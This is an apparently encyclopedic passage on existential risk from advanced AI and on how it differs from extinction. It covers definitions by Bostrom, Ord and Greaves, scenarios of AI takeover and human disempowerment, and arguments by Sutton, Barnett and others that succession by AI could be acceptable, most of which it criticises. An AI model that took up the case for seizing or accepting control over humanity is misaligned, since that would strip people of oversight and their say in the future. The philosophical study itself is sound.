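# Existential risk from advanced AI as a moral concern distinct from human extinction

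## What existential risk means and why it is not the same as extinction

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have held, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. The plainest example is human extinction, the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. But the philosophers who gave the terms their present meaning also included disasters that people would survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. The distinction matters in practice for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems might seize control of the world but leave humans alive, or might carry on a civilisation worth having after the last human had died.

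Fear of human extinction is older than the wider idea of existential risk, but it is also fairly recent. Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that most scientists rejected the possibility that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) identified bones from Siberia and North America as those of mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists also agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the slow running-down of the universe. In 1955, after the hydrogen bomb was developed, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war fought with it might end the human race. The study of existential risk became a separate field only in the early 2000s. Beard and Torres trace it to transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people far beyond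 the present human condition. That hope could fail even if humanity survived, so existential risk in this sense covers more than extinction.

### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Their scope can be personal, local or global, and their intensity can be endurable or terminal. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

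"Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom's examples for a single person include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The prisoner survives but loses the life he might have led. Bostrom applied the same idea to humankind, defining a risk as existential if the disaster it threatens "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

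"Earth-originating intelligent life" includes not only *Homo sapiens* but also whatever humans evolve into and, on a plain reading, intelligent machines that they build. "Potential" refers to what that life could become, so a disaster can be existential even if it leaves everyone about as well off as they are today. "Drastically" excludes small losses, and "permanently" excludes losses from which civilisation could recover.

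Bostrom revised the wording in a 2013 *Global Policy* article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) still uses this version. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The new word "premature" allows for the fact that usable energy will eventually run out. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that such an ending, after astronomical stretches of time, may be the best anyone can hope for, and that calling it an existential risk would be misleading.

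"Desirable" is the harder addition, because applying it requires a judgement about what is worth having. A future full of technology and activity could still be a catastrophe if nothing in it were worth having. In his first paper, Bostrom pointed out a difficulty with deciding what counts as desirable. If a desirable future has to include the people who are alive now, then even a smooth transition to a splendid civilisation eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, since nearly all of those people would have died first unless medicine had learned to extend life a great deal. He declined to resolve the problem.

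In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He uses "humanity" where Bostrom used "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the word needs to be read broadly, to include humans and any descendants or creations that carry on what made human life matter. Which beings fit that description is a separate dispute.

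Ord did not mean "destruction" to be total. He included a permanent collapse in which some minor kinds of flourishing remain, or some remote chance of recovery. He deliberately left the threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis proposes making this explicit by defining the loss as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Other philosophers have sought more exact definitions, including some based on expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Greaves surveys the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

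Writers on the subject often blur the distinction between existential risk and existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis cites two biosecurity researchers, Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who wrote of a pandemic's chance of "causing an existential risk" when they presumably meant causing extinction. A risk can exist even when the catastrophe is impossible. According to Bostrom, the first human-made existential risk was the first atomic bomb test, because some people at the time worried that the explosion would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because the probability was above zero given what was known beforehand.

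### Kinds of existential catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In the 2013 article he named four closely corresponding classes extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. These classes are separated by their relation to technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever get.

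Extinction in this scheme means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. In Bostrom's 2002 AI example, people build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human mind, and give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A primitive society might survive a collapse but never recover, perhaps because its predecessors had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Or a world government might stop progress permanently and use advanced surveillance to suppress every revolt. Bostrom compared this scenario to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. AI would be an obvious tool for the surveillance, though the scenario does not depend on it.

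Most of the AI scenarios short of extinction are cases of flawed realisation, in which civilisation reaches maturity but in a form that achieves only a very small part of what was possible and that nobody can repair. Bostrom described a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it started with. He also described a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, so that the machine works as intended but the world afterwards reflects the peculiar values of its owners or designers.

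In subsequent ruination, civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them. Bostrom's main worry here was that evolution might slowly wear away the things people value. He cited a related argument about a race to colonise space, in which the winners are the replicators that spend all their resources on launching more probes. After enough rounds, no resources are left for anything else. Such a process could take a very long time, but it would still matter now if early choices determine whether the race starts.

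Ord sorts his three classes by what gets locked in. Lock-in means fixing values, institutions or a distribution of power so that later generations cannot change them. Ord writes that the result could be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). The two schemes do not match exactly, because Bostrom's classes depend on how far technology got before things went wrong, while Ord's depend on what is left afterwards. Bostrom classes the world government that halts all progress as permanent stagnation, but under Ord's scheme it would be a dystopia.

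Ord describes a world in which humans deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable without realising it, such as machines incapable of feeling. Convergence Analysis quotes this example among the dystopias that people might bring about because they wanted them. No humans would be left, so by the wording of Ord's three classes it should count as extinction. He presumably classes it as a dystopia because what makes this world so bad is that the replacements cannot feel. If they could feel and their lives went well, he might have judged it differently.

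Neither scheme requires a sudden disaster. Convergence Analysis cites Ord's remark that locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have gone on to something far better. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, and much of the harm may not show until decades later. Ord says such a catastrophe occurs at the point of no return, which may come long before anyone notices a loss.

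### Global catastrophes that civilisation could survive

People often use "existential risk" loosely for any very large danger, but the usual term for that broader group is "global catastrophic risk". Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used this term, loosely by their own account, for risks that might seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale. A Cambridge review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the term still lacks a single precise definition.

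A catastrophe can cause immense suffering without being existential if civilisation could recover from it. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, though he called both extremely horrible. He also did not consider a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan existential, because it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages, though they would be terrible.

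So whether a disaster is existential can depend on facts that nobody would know at the time. Suppose that an attack planned with the help of AI destroyed power grids and food supplies on every continent and killed a billion people. That would be a global catastrophe. It would also be an existential one if the survivors' descendants never managed to rebuild, but that might not be known for centuries. The wiki entry *Existential catastrophe* points out that a regional collapse, however complete, would not qualify.

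### Why extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient

MacAskill and Assadi write that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe. They make this claim near the start of a paper arguing against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but the claim does not depend on whether that rule is right.

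Their example for "not necessary" is a superintelligent AI whose goals differ from those of its makers. It disempowers humanity, so that nearly all humans lose any real influence over the course of events, and creates a future of almost no value. But it conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Pandas survive because another species wants them to, and they have no say in what happens to the planet or even to their own forests. If humans were permanently in that position, they would not be extinct, but the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition or Ord's.

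The panda example stipulates a future of near-zero value, which matters because a critic could agree that this outcome is an existential catastrophe and still say that an AI would do much less harm if it kept humans in reserves but filled the rest of the universe with something worthwhile. The example therefore shows that an existential catastrophe can happen even if humans survive, but not that every permanent loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

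Extinction is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Humanity could die out after a very long history in which it fulfilled its potential, or it could be replaced by descendants whom people would be glad to have as heirs. Beard and Torres mention Olaf Stapledon's early fictional version of such a replacement. He imagined a succession of human species over two billion years. *Homo sapiens*, the first of them, disappears early on, but the lineage continues.

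AI could bring about the same result faster. Later in their paper, MacAskill and Assadi imagine someone who cares only about the survival of the civilisation that humans began. They argue that this person would have no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because even if an AI revolution killed every human, the AI systems would remain to carry on a civilisation of human origin. Most people will think that this person has missed something, but to say what it is, they have to explain what was good about human civilisation and whether the AI systems would have it too.

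The claim that an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction follows almost directly from the definitions, since both Bostrom and Ord wrote them to cover cases that people survive. The claim that extinction need not be an existential catastrophe is less secure because, at least in the AI case, it depends on a further judgement that beings other than humans could take over what mattered about humanity. Someone who thinks that only humans count will treat any early human extinction as an existential catastrophe. Calling extinction a disaster also presupposes, as Bostrom noted, that being alive is not worse than never having existed, an assumption few people will question.

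### Five outcomes from advanced AI

The following outcomes fall on different sides of these distinctions.

- AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value: the species ends, and the AI systems put the world's resources to uses that benefit no one.
- AI rules permanently and keeps some humans alive: AI systems seize power against human wishes (an AI takeover), never give it back, and preserve a human population on terms that humans do not set.
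- Humans die out and AI successors live well: artificial beings take humanity's place as the main shapers of the future, and their lives are worth living.
- A few humans use AI to rule permanently: a small group gains lasting control of the world through AI systems that obey it, and everyone else loses any say.
- Humans lose influence slowly with no takeover: people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until hardly any human has real influence, though nobody has seized power.

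If AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value, the result is both extinction and an existential catastrophe. The panda example is a version of the outcome in which AI rules permanently and keeps some humans alive, but it doesn't specify how many humans there are, how they live, or what the AI does with everything else. The case in which a few humans use AI to rule permanently is close to Bostrom's scenario in which a small group has the first superintelligence. Convergence Analysis cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a slow loss of influence. He described a world that goes wrong, perhaps without a single moment when people agree that it has. Christiano did not call this an existential catastrophe, but the post suggests that it would count as one.

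If humans die out and AI successors live well, that is human extinction, but whether it is a catastrophe depends on what one thinks of the successors.

### "Extinction" in public statements

Public discussion of AI risk mostly uses only the word "extinction". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of leading AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

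Read literally, the sentence covers only two of the five outcomes, the ones in which humans die, including the one in which AI successors live well. The organisers almost certainly had something wider in mind. In their forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped the statement would bring "AI x-risk" (the field's shorthand for existential risk) further into respectable debate. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), also mentions a "broad spectrum" of AI risks and the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe of them.

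There is a fair case for using the word "extinction". Everybody knows what it means, whereas a sentence about the permanent loss of humanity's potential would have needed a paragraph of explanation and might have attracted fewer signatures. But nobody can tell from the sentence whether a signatory also fears a world in which AI rules permanently and keeps some humans alive, or would mind being succeeded by machines that live well. Specialists sometimes use "extinction" and "existential risk" interchangeably too. *Extinction of the human species* does this, but says so and explains that the review covers only existential risks that relate to extinction. Convergence Analysis recommends that writers who mean extinction say "extinction" and keep "existential risk" for the wider idea.

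## Whose future counts as humanity's

Even a writer who uses "extinction" literally has to specify what must not die out. Greaves, Bostrom and Ord all reject the obvious answer, *Homo sapiens*, because other beings might also have what they value about humanity. AI systems are therefore possible heirs to humanity's future, though which of them would qualify, if any, is disputed.

### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

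Greaves begins her survey with the simplest definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She then revises this definition to handle counterexamples.

One counterexample concerns timing. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the extinction has to be premature, as Bostrom also specified.

Greaves argues against defining existential catastrophe in terms of the human species. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists classed them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but that might not be bad. She extends this point to replacement by genetically enhanced people, AI, or mutants of a competing species. From an impartial point of view, none of these need be a catastrophe, provided that the new dominant beings have what made humans special. She names two such properties. The first is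 a high degree of sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, which gives humans more capacity for wellbeing than most other animals. The second is the intelligence that let humans multiply, raise their standard of living and think realistically about settling other planets. She therefore replaces "the human species" in the definition with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

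"On Earth" is wrong too, because physical location has no moral importance in itself. Earth becoming uninhabitable would not be an existential catastrophe if people had already founded thriving settlements elsewhere. But the definition still has to mention Earth. Otherwise, the death of everyone here would not count if an unrelated alien civilisation survived in a distant galaxy. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She offers this only as the best definition in terms of extinction, and then looks for a wider one that includes disasters people survive.

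The words "intelligent" and "Earth-originating" are both still problematic. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, asks what to say if a volcanic winter killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees, which are surely intelligent. Greaves could reply that she means intelligence and sentience of roughly the human degree, though her wording doesn't include that. Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom's remark that a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans were gone. That species would be Earth-originating, but Bostrom did not regard its fate as strictly part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers the phrase humanity "or its descendants", which would include AI systems, since people build them, but exclude a species that evolved independently.

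Ord uses a different test, moral agency. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. An AI system that followed moral arguments and acted on them, but felt nothing, might count as part of humanity under Ord's test but would fail Greaves's. A clever, happy AI system with no interest in right and wrong would pass only Greaves's test.

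### Torres on good and bad extinction

Torres named the two ways in which human extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. In the problem of good extinction, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a new species that is more intelligent, wiser and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with human extinction has to call this outcome an existential catastrophe.

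Bostrom's broader wording faces the problem of bad extinction. Torres imagines that scientists upload a conscious human mind to a computer, where it runs much faster than a brain and copies and improves itself until its descendants far surpass us. The original mind belonged to a religious extremist, and the copies keep his beliefs. They destroy humanity, then develop marvellous technology, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential. Bostrom's definition therefore implies that no existential catastrophe has occurred, although Torres notes that Bostrom wrote a book about how to prevent such an outcome.

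Torres tentatively suggested defining the victims as the present population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both stories, since most readers would be content to become the wiser species but would not want the extremist's copies to replace them. But the answer depends on who "we" are. Some AI researchers would welcome successors that most people would not, so under this definition the two groups could disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened and both be right.

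In later work, Torres distinguished human extinction that leaves successors from extinction that leaves none. This distinction is purely factual, so people who disagree about whether the successors are worth having can still agree on which kind of extinction they are discussing.

### When the killer is itself intelligent life

The difficulty raised by Torres's extremist uploads also arises in the standard story of AI catastrophe. A superintelligence that kills the people who built it, and everyone else, is intelligent and comes from Earth. If a machine can count as "life", then Earth-originating intelligent life has not become extinct, and the scenario does not meet the extinction clause of Bostrom's definition. Yet Bostrom put the scenario in which a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device in the class he later called extinction.

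His definition can still cover the case through its other clause, on the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. That clause applies only if "potential" includes some realistic chance of a good outcome, not just the capacity to produce one. A superintelligence in control of a solar system has more capacity to do something wonderful than humanity ever had, but no prospect of doing so, because it has other goals. Judging the chance of a good outcome requires a view about which AI futures are good.

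Greaves's extra word "sentient" changes the result but makes it depend on whether the machine has experiences, which is uncertain. The machine's victory is the extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth only if it has none. In a footnote, Greaves adds a case that her extinction definition handles badly. A non-sentient AI might take over, let humanity die out, and then create many other beings who live very well. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe, since what fundamentally matters is that many beings have good lives throughout the long future. The table applies the definitions to four versions of a future in which every human dies early, assuming that a machine can count as life.

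| What the AI is like | Bostrom's extinction clause | Greaves's extinction definition | Potential for desirable development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and creates nothing of value | Not met | Met | Destroyed |
| Has experiences, mostly of suffering | Not met | Not met | Destroyed |
| Has experiences and lives well | Not met | Not met | Perhaps preserved |
| Feels nothing but creates others who live well | Not met | Met, at least until the others exist | Perhaps preserved |

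The extinction clause has the same result in every row, so it cannot distinguish good AI successors from bad ones. The last column includes "perhaps" because some people would consider even a happy AI civilisation a catastrophe. They may object to the killing, to the successors' values, or to the loss of humanity as such.

### What would make AI successors valuable

Consciousness is the property people most often ask about, but it is not enough, because a conscious being can be miserable. Greaves asks for wellbeing. Other philosophers doubt that consciousness is even necessary. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes views on which a being without consciousness can merit moral consideration if it has the right kind of desires, preferences and goals. On those views, we might know that an AI system matters morally long before we know whether it feels anything.

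*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* defends AI rights without choosing a basis for moral status. It argues that if no relevant difference between a possible AI system and a human justifies treating the AI as mattering less, the AI has the same claim to rights. This supports the possibility of AI successors that matter as much as people do, but it leaves open which differences are relevant and which real systems lack them.

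*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes a 2018 post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI system is a moral patient, meaning that its suffering matters, from whether satisfying its preferences would be good. A system might suffer terribly if people mistreated it and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. Christiano worried that compassionate people who believe we should care about a system's welfare would conclude that we should be happy with whatever it chooses. He thought a system's preferences matter far more than its experiences for the long-run future, because a system in control of the universe would shape nearly everything else in it.

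Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI. He guessed that the flourishing of an unaligned AI would, on average, recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, which is far below that threshold, though he thought more reflection could change his estimate to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

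He did think that some unaligned AIs would meet it. His argument rested on the golden rule and on a thought experiment that he called insane. In it, a civilisation afraid of destroying itself simulates the evolution of another inside a computer, then shows the simulated inhabitants the real world and hands them control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and, in effect, receive another, and none would have to run the 10 per cent risk. To keep selfish civilisations from exploiting the arrangement, the simulators would hand control only to inhabitants who would have done the same in their place.

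A critic can object that these simulated people are good successors only because they turned out to be decent by our standards, which makes them aligned after all. Christiano would reply that he uses "aligned" more narrowly, for a system that tries to do what its makers want, whereas the simulated people have purposes of their own. That answers the objection about the word, but the example then shows only that some possible minds outside human control would be good heirs. It gives little reason to expect that a company training AI systems for profit would produce one by accident. Christiano himself concluded that people should still strongly prefer to build aligned AI, because that leaves them free to hand over control later, after more thought.

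### Barnett's utilitarian challenge

Matthew Barnett (2024) disputes how much would be lost if people failed to align AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he asks how a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives, should view alignment research. A total utilitarian gives no special weight to human preferences, and so should be pleased if AI systems are conscious and get what they want, whether or not humans want the same things. An AI takeover that killed all humans would also differ from an asteroid strike, which might leave the universe empty, because AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own.

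Barnett considers two reasons why alignment might matter to a utilitarian anyway. Aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. He argues against the idea that consciousness would be rare among unaligned AIs, since it seems to have evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans are both plausibly conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that leading theories, such as global workspace theory, explain consciousness by how a mind processes information and do not require a biological brain. Strange goals are no obstacle either, because an AI system might take as much satisfaction in a paperclip as a person can take in a luxury watch.

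The idea that aligned AIs would create more conscious beings seems more plausible to Barnett, but still weak. Few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Many also want to keep nature as it is, which a utilitarian might consider a waste of resources that could support happy minds. Barnett expects that people in control of aligned AI would mainly spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Economic efficiency would then determine how many conscious AI systems existed, much as it would if the AIs were unaligned. He concludes that alignment work could be good or bad by utilitarian standards and may be roughly neutral.

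He does not oppose alignment, which would help the people alive now. He thinks extinction through AI would be bad mainly because they would die, but he denies that it would be far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades. In his view, thinking otherwise usually requires valuing the human species over and above its members, which he calls speciesist. Whether attachment to humanity as such is a prejudice of this kind is a separate question from the utilitarian one.

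Barnett is more confident about consciousness than his evidence warrants. He supports his claim about octopuses partly with the opinions of his Twitter followers. Even if octopuses are conscious, natural selection shaped both their nervous systems and those of humans, so the case shows at most that consciousness can arise twice in animals, which is little evidence about a computer program. The theories he cites would support his view only if they are true, and he acknowledges that he is speaking of most theories, not all.

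A second weakness is in the comparison between value created deliberately and value created by accident. Suppose that humans with aligned AI spent 99 per cent of the cosmos on consumption and 1 per cent on creating the best lives they could. If those lives were a thousand times better, per unit of resources, than the conscious experience that factories produce as a by-product, the 1 per cent would contain about ten times as much value as the other 99. An unaligned civilisation would match that only if some of its members also wanted to create good lives. Barnett thinks they might, because companies train AI systems largely on human writing, and the systems would absorb human ideas about what is valuable. But he admits that an AI can learn a human concept without sharing the preference that goes with it.

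Barnett's argument is strong against anyone who assumes that an unaligned AI civilisation would be worth nothing. To reach neutrality, he needs the much stronger claim that the good and bad differences between the two civilisations roughly cancel, which uncertainty in both directions doesn't establish.

### Sutton, Faggella and the case for succession

Barnett asks how bad it would be to lose control to AI. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training by reward), encourages people to look forward to succession by AI. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* presents AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

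In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation runs the world on behalf of a united humanity, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He also sees the change as a transition from replication to design. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI systems will be able to design other AI systems. He says we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring or as alien.

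Patel accepts all four steps and still disagrees with Sutton's attitude, which is unusual. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are on opposite sides, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Better forecasts might bring them to agree, but wouldn't do the same for Patel and Sutton, who already agree on the four steps.

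Patel's main objection is that kinship alone doesn't make a successor acceptable. The Nazis were human, and nobody would be content to hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, that the present world is "pretty bad", and that it would be aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants. Patel replies that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that someone unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was coming. He proposes treating AI as parents treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their lives. Sutton doubts that everyone can agree on any values, though he adds that change should be voluntary.

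That last condition weakens his case considerably. Voluntary enhancement over many generations would be close to Greaves's example of harmless evolution, but succession by systems that seize power would violate the condition. Sutton's argument for inevitability applies to both, so it gives no reason to welcome whichever one happens. Even if some succession is inevitable, people may be able to affect when it happens and what the successors are like.

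Sutton also makes a moral argument that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. This is a serious concern if such systems have interests of their own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that anyone who creates AI systems that merit moral consideration will find it extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. But a duty not to enslave such beings would not require people to hand the world over to them. Developers could also avoid having to choose between enslaving and obeying them by not creating them until people know how to treat them well and live with them safely.

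Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on what should follow humanity, sets a stricter standard. In *Richard Sutton - Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton as guest, he describes his project as working out how to define and create a "worthy successor". Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* explains the term as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give it control, and contrasts this ambition with the humanist view that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Because he requires worthiness, Faggella can agree with Patel that some successors would be terrible. But the standard is hard to apply, because greater intelligence does not show that a system is worthy, and "humanity" has no procedure for giving its consent. A few enthusiasts could judge a system worthy and give it control while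 most people objected.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. Before this handover, there should be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives. They should also be good at moral philosophy, stable in their preferences, willing to change their values for good reasons, and tested on lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. Humans need not die out under this proposal, and might keep the resources near Earth while AI systems used distant space to produce as much value as possible.

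Bentham's Bulldog argues that an unreflective future would waste most of its potential value. He guesses that a world guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best world, and that a world without any such guidance would have less than 10 per cent of that. The default human future would then have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, lend some support to the underlying worry, since they doubt that human preferences, which include those of sadists, are the right target for AI. But if so much depends on moral philosophy, a mistaken AI philosopher would do as much damage as a mistaken human one. Bentham's Bulldog also notes that the ideal world of the total view might be actively bad on a rival view if it were full of lives only slightly worth living. His conditions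 rule out any unaligned AI, so his argument doesn't support handing over soon or to whatever system wins a race.

### Why deliberate replacement is a gamble

Suppose someone has no preference between humans and machines and wants only as much wellbeing as possible. Let *H* be the value of a future in which humans stay in control, and *S* the value of a successor civilisation if its members are conscious and live well. Let *p* be the probability that they are, and assume for simplicity that the civilisation is worth nothing if they aren't. Replacing humanity then has an expected value of *pS*, so it is better than keeping humans in control only if *pS* is greater than *H*. If *S* equals *H*, replacement is worse whenever *p* is below 1. If *p* is one half, *S* would have to be more than twice *H*.

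AI successors might be more valuable than the human future. Computers could perhaps support far more minds than biology can, and Barnett and Bentham's Bulldog would both expect humans to use the cosmos badly. But humans in control can also study the question and hand over later, so the comparison has to include that option. Suppose the human future has value *H*, and successors would have value 3*H* if conscious and none otherwise, with a one-half probability that they are conscious. Immediate replacement then has an expected value of 1.5*H*. If people could first find out whether the successors would be conscious, and hand over only if they would be, the expected value would be 2*H*, the average of 3*H* and *H*. Waiting is better unless delay destroys more than a quarter of that value.

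This calculation assumes that people can find out whether machines are conscious, that they don't ruin everything in the meantime, and that they would give up power if the answer favoured it. An advocate of succession can challenge all three assumptions. If nobody can ever find out, waiting achieves much less. But then anyone who replaces humanity does so without evidence that the successors are conscious, and if they feel nothing, nobody will be left to reverse the decision. Asking the systems would not help much. Christiano pointed out that developers will be able to optimise AI to seem sympathetic, so a system could convince people that it deserved the future whether or not it did.

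Assuming that a failed replacement is worth nothing favours the gambler, because a successor civilisation might be conscious and suffer, either because its rulers are cruel or because they are indifferent to the minds that do their work. Its value would then be negative. But the possibility in Greaves's footnote, that a successor that felt nothing could still create beings who lived well, raises the odds a little. The gambler therefore needs to estimate the probability that the whole future contains enough good lives, and whether the first AI systems are conscious is only one part of that estimate.

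Adopting the view that preferences matter without consciousness does not remove the gamble either. AI successors could easily qualify on that view, since systems that pursue goals may be much easier to recognise than systems that feel. But philosophers disagree about whether satisfying an unfelt preference has any value. Someone who replaced humanity for the sake of such preferences would be betting the future on a disputed theory of value, rather than on the unanswered question of whether AI systems feel, which is the bet facing someone who cares only about wellbeing.

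## How much must be lost, and how permanently

Replacing humanity with AI systems that may or may not feel anything could be a bad gamble without being as bad as certain extinction. Whether it amounts to an existential catastrophe depends on how the loss is measured and how large it has to be. Philosophers have proposed measuring the value an event actually destroys, the expected value it destroys, or the potential it destroys.

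Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use two stories to show why the definition of existential catastrophe matters. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If existential catastrophe means extinction, the catastrophe was the eruption, although the worst of the damage came when the regime took power. In the second, a regime takes over and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so it doesn't clearly settle whether this takeover counts. If it counts and people later escape, the loss was not permanent, but if it doesn't count, the term leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent.

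### Value actually lost

Greaves first considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She takes that value to be the difference in value between the future as it would go and the future if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. It therefore includes the good and harm that humans do to other animals, but not the pleasures of aliens we never meet, because they would have those pleasures either way. Because the definition uses a difference between two futures, we can talk about fractions of that value without first deciding which future has a value of exactly zero.

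On this definition, people could never be certain at the time that an existential catastrophe had happened. Suppose a dictator used AI to take over the world and seemed very likely to rule forever. If the regime unexpectedly fell ten years later, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. People could still have called it an existential risk beforehand.

It also follows that harmless acts can count as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road slightly changes the timing of later events, which eventually changes who is born. If one of those people founds a permanent tyranny a century later, helping the pedestrian counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but perhaps acceptable, because nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and refusing to help was equally likely to lead to disaster.

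One way to avoid the result is to count only the harm contained in the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami. But that would also exclude extinction and permanent dictatorship, since most of what makes them so bad is spread over the future that follows. Another way is to count only losses that follow predictably from the event, but that is already close to measuring expected value.

### Expected value lost

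For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns this into a test. It compares the fall in expected value that an event would cause with the fall that immediate, painless extinction would cause. The event is an existential catastrophe if its fall is more than a large fraction of extinction's:

EV(now) − EV(*C*) > α × [EV(now) − EV(*X*)]

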